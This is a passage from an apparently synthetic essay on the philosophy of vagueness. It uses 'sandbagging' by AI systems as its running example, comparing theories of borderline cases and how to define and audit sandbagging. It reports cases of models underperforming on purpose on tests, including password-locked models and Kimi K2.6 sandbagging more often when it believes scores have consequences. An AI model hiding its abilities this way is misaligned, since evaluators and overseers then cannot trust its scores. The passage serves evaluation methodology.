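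"There is" sentences have the same problem. Suppose that a thing is fragile if it breaks in enough of 100 varied cases, and that any threshold from 10 to 50 is admissible. It is then super-true that there is a number *n* such that a thing that breaks in *n* cases is fragile and one that breaks in *n* − 1 cases isn't. But this isn't super-true of any particular number. The claim that there is such a number sounds like the sharp boundary that epistemicists believe in and supervaluationists wanted to avoid.

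Fine would say that the sentence is true because every precisification has a cut-off somewhere, not because they all share one. He calls this "truth-value shift". We expect a single number to make the sentence true, and are puzzled when the number changes from one precisification to the next. He adds that a number can seem arbitrary even without vagueness. For example, some straw breaks the camel's back, although it seems arbitrary that it is that straw rather than the one before.

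Denying that there is a cut-off also leads to a problem. If there were no such *n*, then whenever a thing that breaks in *n* cases is fragile, one that breaks in *n* − 1 cases would be too. A thing that breaks in all 100 cases is fragile, so a thing that breaks in 99 would be fragile, and after 99 more steps we would absurdly conclude that a thing that never breaks is fragile. This is a version of the sorites paradox. Supervaluationists can reject the claim that every step holds, because it is false on every precisification. This seems a good reason to accept some strange "there is" sentences, although other theories also offer ways out of the paradox.

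People's intuitions about "or" sentences differ, and Braun and Sider acknowledge that some supervaluationists treat the apparent truth of these sentences as evidence for supervaluationism. Supervaluationists also hold that "C sandbags and C doesn't" is super-false. This fits the logic most people use, though in experiments some participants accept such contradictions about borderline cases.

A super-true sentence can still mislead readers. If an auditor writes "Three of the five systems sandbagged", readers will expect the auditor to be able to name the three. They might even suspend three systems, and so choose a definition without noticing. It is safer to write that the count is three under every definition, and then list the three systems for each.

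### Vagueness in "admissible"

The list of admissible precisifications may have no clear boundary. G and U stay on the list if C is a borderline case of sandbagging and drop out if C is clearly not sandbagging. But some people may find it unclear whether confusion is *clearly* not sandbagging. Similarly, Herbert is Fine's borderline case of baldness, and his friend James, who has slightly less hair, may be neither clearly bald nor clearly a borderline case. This is higher-order vagueness, and Fine thinks most vague words in ordinary language have it.

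We can represent indeterminacy about which cases are borderline by giving each precisification its own list of admissible precisifications. Suppose that G and U each have the list G, I, U, while I and N each have the list I, N. Relative to G, C is a borderline case, because C sandbags on G but not on I. Relative to I, C determinately doesn't sandbag, because it sandbags on neither I nor N. "C is a borderline case of sandbagging" is therefore true on G and U but false on I and N, so it is indeterminate whether C is a borderline case.

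Crispin Wright and Delia Graff argued that global validity is inconsistent with higher-order vagueness if there are no sharp jumps at any level. Their argument applies to a long series of systems, each slightly less of a sandbagger than the one before, but three are enough to show how it works. The first clearly sandbags and the third clearly doesn't. To rule out sharp jumps, we assume that if one system in the series determinately sandbags, the next doesn't determinately not sandbag. We assume the same for "determinately sandbags" in place of "sandbags", and so on. The argument then goes as follows:

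1. The third system doesn't sandbag. By global validity, it determinately doesn't sandbag.
2. Since there are no sharp jumps, the second system doesn't determinately sandbag. By global validity again, it determinately doesn't determinately sandbag.
3. Since there are no sharp jumps at the next level either, the first system doesn't determinately determinately sandbag.
4. But the first system sandbags. Applying global validity twice, it determinately determinately sandbags, which contradicts the third step.

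Under local validity, we can't add "determinately" to a sentence just because we have asserted it, so the argument stops at the first step. This is one of Varzi's main reasons for preferring local validity.

Those who want to keep global validity can deny that the single word "determinately" can express all higher-order vagueness. Keefe holds that the vagueness of "determinately" can be described only with a further word, "determinately-2", whose own vagueness needs a third. Williamson compares using a word to measure its own vagueness to saying that a cloud has an exact length because it is exactly as long as itself. Varzi once sympathised with this hierarchy but no longer finds it fully acceptable. When people say that everything in the world is determinately one way or another, they don't seem to mean one level of a hierarchy. Weatherson also asks why we should explain ordinary vagueness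 by a list of precisifications but higher-order vagueness by the unclarity of that list.

We can be cautious without solving this problem. Fine describes a strict notion of truth on which "anything that smacks of being a borderline case" counts as a clear borderline case. In practice, this means keeping a precisification such as G on the list when we are unsure whether it is admissible. We can then assert less about C, but we are less likely to have to retract anything. There will also be doubts about which precisifications are doubtful, but they matter less as more are included.

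### Whether super-truth is truth

We normally expect "C sandbags" to be true if and only if C sandbags. This no longer holds if truth is super-truth, because on definition G, C sandbags but "C sandbags" isn't super-true.

Fine distinguishes two notions of truth. In the first, "C sandbags" is true if and only if C sandbags, and the same holds for every other sentence, including vague ones. This kind of truth is therefore exactly as vague as the sentence it applies to, so if it is indeterminate whether C sandbags, it is also indeterminate whether "C sandbags" is true. Fine considers this notion more basic and defines ordinary truth as being *definitely* true in this sense.

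A supervaluationist could instead take truth itself as the basic notion. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) defends such a view, which gives up truth-value gaps and keeps classical logic and the normal connection between a sentence and its truth. On this view, "C sandbags" is either true or false, but it is indeterminate which. This needn't be epistemicism, because the indeterminacy still comes from an unsettled meaning, not from a hidden fact. The view also allows for the 50% chance that an unflipped coin would have landed heads, because a sentence that isn't super-true could still be true.

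Another doubt, raised by David Sanford and later by Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, is whether we can learn anything about a vague language by studying precise ones. Having borderline cases seems to be part of the meaning of "small", and a precise replacement wouldn't have any. Varzi answers that a precisification can be one of the precise interpretations our actual usage allows, rather than a different language we might have spoken. Fine holds that the ways we could sharpen a word are already part of its meaning. The word "determinately" also lets us say that a case is borderline even when we use a precise definition. Definition G has an exact boundary, but "C neither determinately sandbags nor determinately doesn't" is still true on it, because the truth of that sentence depends on the other definitions too.

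Braun and Sider use almost the same machinery but see no benefit in identifying super-truth with truth. They think a sentence must have a single meaning to be true, so no vague sentence is strictly true. They call a sentence "approximately true" if it is true on every legitimate way of making it precise, and they think speakers may assert such sentences as long as they can harmlessly ignore the vagueness. They would allow an auditor to say that A sandbagged. "C or D sandbagged" is also approximately true, but they would advise against asserting it because it draws attention to the vagueness that the auditor would have to ignore.

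## Alternatives to supervaluationism

Several rivals to supervaluationism differ mainly over whether a sentence about a borderline case is true, and so over what an auditor may report. System C, the invented system whose score fell by 18 points because the marking confused it, is a borderline case because definitions G and U count this as sandbagging and definition I doesn't. Supervaluationists therefore hold that "C sandbags" is neither true nor false, and that the auditor shouldn't assert it.

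### Semantic nihilism

Semantic nihilists hold that a vague sentence is never true or false, even when it describes a clear case. Frege accepted this view, but few philosophers have defended it recently. Braun and Sider do, because they think vagueness closely resembles ambiguity. Someone might argue that all bats have wings and the baseball player Barry Bonds swung a bat, so Bonds swung something with wings. We can't judge this argument until somebody says which kind of bat each sentence is about. Braun and Sider think a vague sentence also has many possible meanings, which speakers hardly ever narrow down to one. So on their view, "A million piled stones are a heap" and "Snow is white" aren't true, and even "If five piled stones are a heap, then five piled stones are a heap" isn't true.

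Sider supplies the best-candidate test but rejects supervaluationism. These positions are consistent because the test only determines whether a word has a single meaning. If several candidate meanings tie for best, we still have to decide whether sentences containing the word can be true.

Braun and Sider see no need for people to stop saying that snow is white. The sentence is approximately true (true on every legitimate way of making it precise), and demanding more would be fussy. To ignore a sentence's vagueness, in their sense, is to use the sentence as if it had one precise meaning. Most people do this without noticing. A philosopher can also do it deliberately, for example by telling someone who needs a chair, "There is a chair in the next room," while believing that the vagueness of "chair" keeps the sentence from being true.

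An auditor can't harmlessly ignore the vagueness of "C sandbagged", because whether C sandbagged depends on the definition chosen. The auditor should assert neither "C sandbagged" nor "C didn't sandbag".

Braun and Sider also advise against most "or" sentences about borderline cases, such as "C or D sandbagged", but they describe a case where one sounds better. Goldfinger makes James Bond draw a card to decide whether Bond will be killed by a bull, if the card is red, or by poison, if it is pink. The card is on the border between red and pink. Bond can say with relief that it is red or pink, because he is a skilled bullfighter and has an antidote to the poison. Similarly, an auditor might say that C or D sandbagged if a single case of sandbagging by either system meant repeating the whole test.

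Nihilism also fits the way people react to the sorites paradox. If you ask somebody exactly how many stones make a heap, they will probably say that it depends on what you mean by "heap". If "heap" means a pile of at least 40 stones, the false step in the paradox is the one from 39 stones to 40. Other definitions make different steps false, so we can't say which step is false until somebody chooses a definition.

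One objection is that the theory undermines itself. The words used to state it, such as "legitimate" and "express", are vague too, so by its own standard the theory isn't true. Braun and Sider accept this and say that their sentences are approximately true, like nearly everything people sensibly assert. They add that God could choose precise meanings for these words and state a version that is strictly true. The theory is therefore odd, but it doesn't seem inconsistent.

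It is harder to explain why truth on every reading should make a sentence good enough to assert. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, imagines someone who says that Bonny went to the bank, without meaning either kind of bank. Bonny has visited both kinds, so the sentence is true on both readings, but the speaker hasn't asserted anything. Braun and Sider could reply that vagueness only resembles ambiguity. They note that the meanings of an ambiguous word fall into a few separate groups, and speakers have one group in mind when they use the word. The precise meanings of "heap" are much closer together, and it rarely matters which one we choose.

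This reply is less convincing for "sandbagging". G is about scores and I is about deliberate errors, so they look more like two meanings of "bank" than like heaps of 40 and 41 stones. A speaker who has never chosen between them may be overlooking an important difference.

### Epistemicism

Epistemicists think that "sandbagging" has exactly one of the candidate meanings and that "C sandbags" is therefore already true or false, but that nobody can find out which. *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes* (Domosławski 2022) explains and defends the best-known version, which Timothy Williamson published in 1994.

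Williamson starts from two principles about truth. If somebody says that C sandbags, the remark is true if and only if C sandbags, and false if and only if C doesn't. By classical logic, C either sandbags or doesn't, so the remark is either true or false. The same reasoning applies to every system, however borderline, so there must be an exact boundary between those that sandbag and those that don't.

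Epistemicists then have to explain why we can't find this boundary. What a word means depends on how people use it, and people could easily have used it slightly differently. This would have moved the boundary slightly without anyone noticing. A belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it couldn't easily have been wrong, so even a correct belief about where the boundary lies wouldn't be knowledge.

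Suppose sandbagging depended only on how far a score falls, and our usage happened to set the cut-off at 17 points. C's score fell by 18, so C sandbags. If a few people had used the word more strictly, the cut-off might have been 19. Someone with the same evidence would then have said "C sandbags" and been wrong. So a person who says it now is right by luck, and therefore doesn't know that C sandbags.

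A's score fell by 30 points, so A would still count as sandbagging if usage had been slightly different. If our knowledge of the cut-off has a margin for error of 3 points, then for all we know the cut-off lies anywhere from 14 to 20. We can know that a system sandbags if its score fell by at least 20 points, and that it doesn't if its score fell by less than 14.

This explanation suits words with a scale, such as "tall", better than it suits the choice between definitions G and I. Moving from a fall of 17 points to one of 19 is a small change of meaning, but moving from low scores to deliberate errors is a large one. To explain why we can't know which of these "sandbagging" means, epistemicists would have to say that the word would have had the other meaning if a few of our remarks had been different. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the idea that small changes in use produce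 small changes in meaning.

The epistemicist auditor should assert neither that C sandbagged nor that it didn't, because one of these claims is true but the auditor can't know which. An epistemicist can also say that one of the two colleagues who disagree about Fable is right, although no further test would show which one.

Many philosophers find it incredible that our use of a word could select a cut-off of 17 points instead of 16. Domosławski offers two replies for epistemicists. First, supervaluationists have the same problem, since they need usage to determine exactly which precisifications are admissible. (They can answer that admissibility is vague too.) Second, classical logic is better established than our intuitions about what usage can do, so we should trust the logic.

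Williamson also points out that meaning can depend on use even if nobody can calculate meaning from use. Rosanna Keefe answers that this kind of dependence doesn't fix a boundary. Similarly, a rule that identical exam scripts must get the same mark doesn't set the pass mark.

MacFarlane argues that even if usage selects a cut-off, this wouldn't explain how people understand one another. He imagines a chemist who tells an assistant to clean "this test tube". When the assistant asks which one, the chemist can say only that it is one of the nearby ones, and insists that a speaker doesn't need to know more than that. The assistant can't understand the instruction.

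Epistemicists usually reply that people can share a meaning they only partly grasp. Someone who believes arthritis can affect the thigh still means arthritis by the word, because they intend to use it as everyone else does. MacFarlane accepts this for the general meaning of "tall", but that meaning lets speakers draw the line in different places on different occasions. A hearer would need to know where this particular speaker has drawn it, which the community's usage doesn't determine. "Sandbagging" is probably similar, since a tester could reasonably require a fall of 5 points in one study and 10 in another.

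### Ramsey semantics

Williamson has another way to defend sharp boundaries. If our usage doesn't do enough to make "C sandbags" true, he suggests, it has thereby done enough to make it false. An example from mathematics counts against this. When working with real numbers, mathematicians usually define square roots only for numbers that aren't negative:

If x is at least 0, then y is the square root of x if and only if y² = x and y is at least 0.

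This definition doesn't apply to −4. Williamson's suggestion would imply that −4 has no square root of any kind. But mathematicians extend the definition to complex numbers, where −4 has a square root, and don't think this contradicts the original. It seems better to say that the original left open whether −4 has a square root.

Hannes Leitgeb's Ramsey semantics allows such gaps without giving up classical logic or the usual principles of truth. An interpretation assigns an exact meaning to each word, and it is admissible if it fits all the constraints on those meanings, including the definition above. "2 is the square root of 4" is true on every admissible interpretation, and "2 is the square root of 9" is false on every one. "2 is the square root of −4" is true on some and false on others, because the definition does not cover −4.

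The standard theory assumes that a language has just one intended interpretation, and defines truth as truth on that interpretation. Leitgeb assumes only that there is at least one admissible interpretation, and defines truth in terms of one of them without saying which. The approach is named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who restated scientific theories by saying that there is something that fits a theory's description, instead of naming that thing.

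We often reason like this in algebra. Suppose we stipulate only that z² = 4. Some number satisfies this, so we can call one such number z and conclude that it is even and that it is either positive or negative. But we haven't chosen between 2 and −2, and we can't find out which one z is by studying it further.

If the admissible interpretations of "sandbagging" are G, I and U, truth is truth on one of these, the same one for every sentence. Only D sandbags under I, only C under G, and both under U. So "C or D sandbags" is true, and so is at least one of its disjuncts, as we would normally expect. "C sandbags" is true if and only if C sandbags. The rules of proof that caused trouble for super-truth also hold, even after we add "determinately" to the language, because Leitgeb uses "determinately" for what the facts settle, not for truth.

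On this view, the auditor can report that A determinately sandbagged and that it is indeterminate whether C did. Leitgeb leaves the question of when people should assert indeterminate sentences for later work. But it would be strange to assert "C sandbagged", because nothing could count as evidence for it, even if it is true.

The view's main drawback is that "C sandbags" could be true without any fact about C, or about how we use the word, making it true. An epistemicist at least says that usage somehow settles whether the sentence is true. Leitgeb would reply that calling the sentence true or false only means that there is an admissible interpretation and that it gives an answer, as every exact interpretation does. If only one interpretation were admissible, Leitgeb would agree with the epistemicist about where the boundary lies.

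Ramsey semantics is especially useful for partial definitions. Carnap's rule for "soluble", which covers only things that somebody has put into water, has the same form as the definition of square roots. A definition of "sandbagging" that covered only systems with a known baseline score would also have this form. We could reason with either word using ordinary logic and extend its definition later.

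### Vagueness as indecision

MacFarlane thinks that calling something "large" can do more than describe it. Suppose you start work at a plant that sorts apples by size on a belt marked with a millimetre grid. Your supervisor points at an apple and says, "That's a large one." You can already see from the grid how big the apple is, but you learn how big an apple must be to count as large here.

MacFarlane therefore treats the supervisor's remark as proposing a plan for how you should both use "large", and your agreement as adopting that plan. The idea comes from Allan Gibbard's account of "ought", on which to judge that you ought to pack now is to plan to pack, not to recognise a fact.

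A set of pairs can represent everything that you and the supervisor accept. Each pair combines a way the world might be with a complete plan for where to set the cut-offs. When you accept a remark, you discard the pairs on which it is false. If the supervisor calls an 84 mm apple large, you discard every pair whose plan sets the cut-off above 84 mm. Some of the remaining pairs count an 83 mm apple as large and others don't, so the supervisor could go on to call it large or not large.

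Some remarks rule out combinations of facts and plans. "Most of the apples in this plant are large" is compatible with most of them being under 80 mm, and with a plan to call apples large only if they are over 80 mm, but not with both at once.

On this view, vagueness is literally indecision. You might have decided to count an 84 mm apple as large but not whether to count a 78 mm one, just as you might plan to buy toothpaste without having decided which kind.

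A supervaluationist auditor shouldn't say that C sandbagged, because it isn't true. MacFarlane would let the auditor say it as a proposal to count confused systems as sandbagging, and readers could accept or reject that proposal. Readers could also accept that C or D sandbagged while leaving open which, just as detectives can accept that Smith or Jones committed a murder before they know which of them did.

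It usually seems wrong to call an 84 mm apple large and an 83 mm one not large. MacFarlane attributes this to our practical reasons for staying flexible. Suppose college admissions officers want to admit between 90 and 100 students. They can start with the clearest acceptances and rejections, but it would be unwise to fix an exact cut-off score before reading all the files, because a large group of applicants might have scores just below it. But in the apple plant, where every apple has to go into one crate or another, an exact line might be sensible.

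We may still not know where some boundaries are, but we can find them by measuring. Suppose the supervisor calls an apple small, and you can tell only that it is between 55 and 65 mm across. From then on, anything smaller than that apple counts as small, but you won't know exactly where the line is until you measure the apple. An epistemicist's boundary would stay hidden even if you measured every apple and knew everything anyone had said about them.

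The drawback is that a verdict about a borderline case becomes partly a decision about how to use a word. The supervisor has the authority to make that decision, and a new employee has good reason to go along. Neither of the colleagues who disagree about Fable has that authority, and the one who accuses Fable of sandbagging probably means to describe Fable, not to propose a policy for using the word. A remark can do both when the hearer doesn't know all the facts, but both colleagues know them, so the accusation can only be a proposal. An auditor who follows MacFarlane should therefore label a verdict on C as a proposal, so that readers don't mistake it for a finding.

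### "Tall and not tall"

Supervaluationists and all four rivals agree that nobody can be tall and not tall in the same precise sense. But people sometimes describe borderline cases this way, for example by saying that a moderately wealthy woman is rich and isn't rich. Ripley, in *Contradictions at the borders*, calls these sentences borderline contradictions and tested how far people agree with them, using sentences such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square".

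Experiments on vague words have led researchers to opposite conclusions. In 1999, Bonini and colleagues asked Italian speakers to apply vague words to borderline cases, and concluded that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, as epistemicists believe. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, argue that the Italian results partly support theories on which some sentences are neither true nor false, and report new evidence for such theories.

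In a later experiment on relative adjectives, a class that includes "tall", participants accepted descriptions of the form "tall and not tall" as well as "neither tall nor not tall". They much preferred "neither", even though the two are equivalent in classical logic. Someone who is neither tall nor not tall is not tall, and is also not *not* tall, which means they are tall.

Supervaluationists can't accept either description as literally true, because both are false on every precisification. Subvaluationism, on which a sentence is true if it is true on *at least one* precisification, doesn't help much. It makes "C sandbags" true because of G and "C doesn't sandbag" true because of I, but no single definition makes "C sandbags and C doesn't sandbag" true. Alxatib and Pelletier propose a theory that combines supervaluationism with subvaluationism and relies partly on how people use sentences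 in conversation.

Nihilists have a good explanation of "neither". Braun and Sider consider someone who says that five piled stones are not a heap, and not *not* a heap either. They suggest that the speaker may be using "not" to reject a choice of words, as in "It's not warm, it's boiling". The speaker is then refusing both descriptions, as nihilists recommend. Epistemicists could say something similar about a speaker who refuses both because they don't know which is correct.

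"Both tall and not tall" needs a different explanation. Perhaps people change standards mid-sentence, so that someone is tall by one standard and not tall by another. Leitgeb suggests that the steps of a sorites argument sound true because of a similar switch, in which we read "bald" slightly differently in the two halves of a step. Supervaluationists, nihilists and epistemicists could all adopt this explanation, since none of them has to deny that speakers sometimes shift standards. Égré makes the idea of shifting standards more exact with a model in which people perceive heights with random error and compare them with their own standards, which differ for "tall" and "clearly tall". Égré uses the model to derive how often people accept "tall and not tall" compared with "tall" and "not tall" separately.

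On MacFarlane's view, no complete plan counts the same man as both tall and not tall, so hearers who literally accepted that a man is both would have no world-plan pairs left. MacFarlane could say that people use the contradiction to show that they haven't decided where to draw the line.

If the two colleagues agreed that Fable "sandbagged and didn't sandbag", they would probably also be shifting between using "Fable" for the whole service and using it for the trained network.

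## Writing and checking a sharper definition

None of these theories gives an auditor a reason to say that system C sandbags or that it doesn't. If the auditor's job requires an answer, somebody has to stipulate a sharper meaning for "sandbags". The most obvious form of definition fails, as Rudolf Carnap found when he tried to define "soluble".

### The burnt match

A natural definition is that a thing is soluble if and only if, whenever somebody puts it into water, it dissolves. Let D(x) mean that x is soluble, T(x) that somebody puts x into water, and R(x) that x dissolves. Leaving out times, the definition is:

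D(x) ↔ (T(x) → R(x))

The single arrow is a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning*, considers a wooden match that burned up without ever being put in water. T is false of the match, so "T → R" is true of it, and the match is soluble under the definition, as is everything else that has never been in water.

This mistake is easy to repeat. Suppose a company defines an honest model as one that has told the truth whenever a tester questioned it, and a sandbagging model as one that has deliberately given wrong answers whenever a tester questioned it. A model that no tester has ever questioned meets both definitions.

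Carnap concluded that no definition of this kind would work. His own rule, that if somebody puts x into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves, is what he called a reduction sentence:

T(x) → (D(x) ↔ R(x))

The table compares this rule with the first definition and with another that Carnap considered, in which "soluble" means that somebody has put the thing into water and it dissolved.

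| Thing | "If in water, it dissolves" | "In water, and it dissolves" | Reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar lump that dissolved in tea | Soluble | Soluble | Soluble |
| Pebble that sat in a pond | Not soluble | Not soluble | Not soluble |
| Match that burned up dry | Soluble | Not soluble | Undecided |
| Sugar lump still in the bowl | Soluble | Not soluble | Undecided |

Each definition gets one of the last two cases wrong. Carnap thought that adopting either would mean deciding arbitrarily about untested things, and that scientists usually prefer to leave such cases open until they know more. If they adopt a full definition too early, they will have to withdraw it later, but they can add a second reduction sentence while keeping the first.

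For "soluble", he suggested adding a law that two things made of the same substance are either both soluble or both not. The match then isn't soluble, because other pieces of wood have been in water without dissolving, and the lump in the bowl is soluble, because other lumps of its substance have dissolved. If nobody has ever put a substance into water, the solubility of a lump of it remains undecided. People discover such a law by testing things, but continuing to use it for untested things is a convention.

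Adding rules isn't always harmless, though. Scientists can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, by the movement of a magnetic needle or by the amount of silver it draws out of a solution. Using all three as rules for "current" commits them to factual claims, for example that a given movement of the needle always goes with a given amount of silver. Now suppose that an auditor adopts two rules for "sandbagging":

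- If a system has taken a marked test and an equally difficult unmarked one, it sandbags on the marked test if and only if it scores at least 10 points lower.
- If the auditor has found out the reason for every wrong answer, the system sandbags if and only if at least one was deliberate.

Each rule is harmless on its own, but together they imply that, among systems examined in both ways, a system's score falls sharply exactly when it makes deliberate errors. C's score fell by 18 points without a deliberate error, so the rules imply that C both sandbags and doesn't. The auditor could drop one of the rules, or keep the first only for systems whose reasons nobody can find out.

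Reduction sentences also leave out what would happen in untested cases, which is usually what we want to know. Anthony objects in *Dispositions and modals* that when we learn a thing is fragile, we learn roughly what would happen if someone hit it, but nothing about whether anyone has. An auditor often wants to know about a system precisely because nobody has tried it in the relevant circumstances. A definition of a tendency therefore needs to cover possible cases as well as actual ones, and we need to stipulate which possible cases it covers.

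### Explication

Carnap later used the word "explication" for replacing a vague word with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four criteria for a good replacement. It should be similar enough to the old word to use in most of the same cases, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (meaning that it helps us state many general laws), and be as simple as the other three criteria allow. His example was "fish", which people once applied to whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower word that was further from ordinary usage but much more useful for stating general truths about the animals it covers.

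Definition G of sandbagging (a fall of at least 10 points) is exact and simple, but Definition I (at least one deliberately wrong answer) is closer to how people use the word. It is too early to compare how fruitful they are, because that depends on whether deliberate errors share a mechanism. Since these criteria can conflict, two sensible people could choose different explications without either being mistaken.

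The usual worry about explication is that it changes the subject. P. F. Strawson said that giving scientific definitions to someone with a philosophical question about ordinary concepts is like handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. With "sandbagging", changing the subject could have practical effects. Suppose a developer adopts G and then rewrites the marked test so that the marking no longer confuses C. C's score goes back up to 80, and the share of the five systems that count as sandbagging under G falls from 60% to 40%. The developer can truthfully report this as an improvement, but no system makes fewer deliberate errors than before, so the report would mislead anyone worried about systems hiding what they can do.

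But we can also apply a word to new things without changing its meaning. Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, gives the example of thick glassware that is sturdy but cracks under sudden heat. Once we count heat as a kind of stress, we can call the glassware fragile. He thinks "fragile" still means what it did before, roughly that a thing would break under fairly light and sudden stress. Applying "sandbagging" to language models as well as pool players may have been a similar extension. Defining "sandbagging" by scores alone goes further, because it drops the idea that somebody is holding back.

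### Objections to a stipulated definition

Anyone who publishes a definition like this will probably be told that it is wrong. D'Ambrosio recounts in *Clouds and conceptual analysis* that he defined manipulation as intentional, covertly uncooperative influence, which makes a manipulator a sort of false friend. Reviewers and audiences told him that this wasn't manipulation, and each wanted a different definition instead. Some gave examples of manipulation that they said were unintentional or involved no deception. Perhaps 20 definitions were already in print, and he decided that no revision would satisfy everyone.

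He concluded that "manipulation" has a "cloud" of admissible definitions that agree about ordinary cases but disagree about unusual ones, such as unintentional manipulation. English speakers can use either a definition that requires intention or one that doesn't, and we should choose whichever is more useful for our purpose. He doubts that naturalness will decide between them, because he has no idea which is more natural.

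Part of his argument is that competent speakers would agree on a definition if there were a correct one. This doesn't seem to follow, because people who all use a word in the same way may still disagree about how to define it. Most people can use "the" correctly, for example, but couldn't state the rules for it. Disagreement about *cases* is better evidence that a word has no correct definition. In D'Ambrosio's surveys on "see", of more than 300 people each, respondents were divided over whether someone who hallucinates a tiger sees one.

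His reply to the reviewers, that an objector has a different concept in mind, works only for borderline cases. If a definition of manipulation covered openly asking a friend for a lift, the definition would be wrong, because that clearly isn't manipulation. So the definer and the objector first have to ask whether the case is clear.

When they can't agree about that, they can use a test that David Chalmers proposed in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Both sides stop using the disputed word and look for a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find nothing, the dispute was only verbal. In an example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes around the squirrel. Without the words "go around", everyone agrees that he passes to the north,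 east, south and west of it and that he never gets behind its back, so their dispute was only verbal.

The two colleagues who disagree about Fable can also try doing without the word "sandbag". They then agree that the score dropped, that the network did its best with the handicap, and that Anthropic arranged the handicap. So far the dispute looks verbal. But perhaps one of them thinks the tester should throw out the score and the other thinks it should stand. If so, they had a real disagreement all along about what to do. They could then discuss what the tester needed the score for, which seems more likely to resolve it than discussing pool players.

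They also have to ban close substitutes. If they just replace "sandbagged" with "cheated", the argument will go on as before. If they disagree about whether the service *intended* to do badly, they may need to repeat the test with "intended" banned. Chalmers allows that we may eventually reach words we can't replace with anything more basic, and that we then can't use the test to determine whether the dispute is verbal.

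A verbal dispute can still have a correct answer. Two people might know everything about the chemistry of fool's gold and disagree only about whether to call it "gold". If Sider is right that naturalness helps fix meaning, one of them is wrong about the word. A dispute about a word can also be worth having when a contract or law uses it.

### Drafting a definition for an audit

Suppose that the tests of "sandbagging" produce no winner and a regulator needs a definition. The regulator should begin by writing down what it is for. If the purpose is to find out which scores are too low to rely on, G is a reasonable choice, since C's score understates its ability as much as a deliberately low score would. Suppose instead that the regulator wants to know which low scores call for an investigation of the service, and which only call for a better test. Confusion then belongs on one side and deliberate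 underperformance on the other, whoever wanted it. A first draft might be:

*For this audit, a service sandbags on a marked test if it scores at least 5 points lower than on an equally difficult unmarked test, because the service, or somebody who built or instructed it, aimed for worse answers.*

That covers a single act. To define a tendency, the regulator has to specify the manifestation, the range of circumstances, the weight of each circumstance, what to hold constant and the required proportion. The draft could add that a service *tends* to sandbag if it does so on at least 1 in 20 of a published set of equally weighted tests on chemistry, biology and computer security, when the regulator runs the service exactly as customers use it. The regulator should state that the 1 in 20 threshold is arbitrary.

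Sometimes it is better to split a word by circumstance than to pick one setting for it. Mellor imagines a prefabricated bridge that would break if dropped on the way to the site but would easily survive traffic. We can say that the bridge is fragile under dropping but not under vibration, without deciding whether it is fragile overall. We do the same when we say that grease is soluble in oil but not in water. An audit can likewise report that a service tends to sandbag on chemistry tests but not on the others.

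Next, the regulator should check the clear cases. The draft definition counts A, which deliberately lost 30 points, as sandbagging and excludes E, which did its best. If a draft gets either case wrong, the regulator should change the definition or use another word for what it describes.

The masked cases are harder, and they expose a fault in the draft definition. Fable's classifier reacted to the subject of a request, whether or not the request was part of a test, so it would have lowered the score just as much on an unmarked set of language-model engineering problems. The two scores would have matched, and the draft would not have counted the service as sandbagging. It would also miss the models that Taylor and colleagues trained to underperform without a password, if nobody used the password on either test. The definition should instead compare the service's score with the score it would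 have had if neither the service nor anyone else had aimed for worse answers. That score is harder to measure, and an unmarked test becomes one piece of evidence among several.

The set of tests can also hide a tendency. Kimi K2.6 sandbagged about twice as often after training that made it more likely to believe that a high score had consequences, so a set made up of tests that a system believes have no consequences will miss many cases. But such training may create the tendency it is meant to reveal. Mellor handles such cases by including the disposition in its own test, so that a fragile thing is one that would break if stressed *without ceasing to be fragile*. He admits that this explains "fragile" partly in terms of itself, but replies that we can still use it to teach somebody what to call fragile. Even if he is right, an auditor can't apply such a definition without another way to tell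 whether the test has changed the system, such as comparing it with an untouched copy.

Finally, the regulator should publish the verdicts under rival definitions as well as its own. The revised audit definition classifies A and B as sandbagging. It excludes C because nobody aimed for C's low score, and D because it lost only 4 points. The report could say that A sandbagged under all four definitions and E under none, then list which definitions include B, C and D. Under the audit definition, Fable also sandbagged if the handicap lowered its score by at least 5 points. The colleague who denies that Fable sandbagged can still accept this finding, because the regulator has stipulated what "sandbagged" means.

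### When equal rates hide disagreement

People can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means. D'Ambrosio's example is the call to "save democracy", which many people support with different things in mind. Laboratories can likewise report the same percentage while measuring different things. Suppose that three laboratories test the five systems, one using G, one using I and one using U (any fall without an instruction to underperform), and all three report that 60% of the systems sandbagged. The matching figures could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the choice of definition hardly matters.

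But any two of these definitions agree on only three of the five systems. G and I, for example, agree about A, B and E. The totals match because the disagreements cancel out, since G counts C and I counts D instead.

Even three out of five is less impressive than it sounds, since two definitions could agree that often by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

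If two unrelated definitions each classify 60% of systems as sandbagging, both will apply to 36% of systems (0.6 × 0.6) and neither will apply to 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they will agree by chance on 52%. The observed agreement is 60%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. The table adds the audit definition.

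| Definitions compared | Rates | Same verdict | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of G, I and U | 60% and 60% | 3 of 5 | 52% | 0.17 |
| Audit and G, or audit and I | 40% and 60% | 4 of 5 | 48% | 0.62 |
| Audit and U | 40% and 60% | 2 of 5 | 48% | −0.15 |

The audit definition agrees with I much better than G does, even though it gives a different rate from I. Comparing only the rates would have suggested that G agrees better.

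Correcting for chance matters most when the behaviour is rare. If two of 100 systems meet one definition of sandbagging and two different systems meet another, the definitions agree about 96 systems. That looks excellent, but no system meets both definitions, and kappa is about −0.02.

A high kappa shows only that two definitions agree about the systems in the sample. G, I and U would all agree perfectly on a sample that contained only systems like A and E. To find out whether the choice of definition matters, we have to include the awkward cases. It also helps to publish the verdict on each system, because readers can't work out the verdicts from an agreement rate.

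### A definition in law

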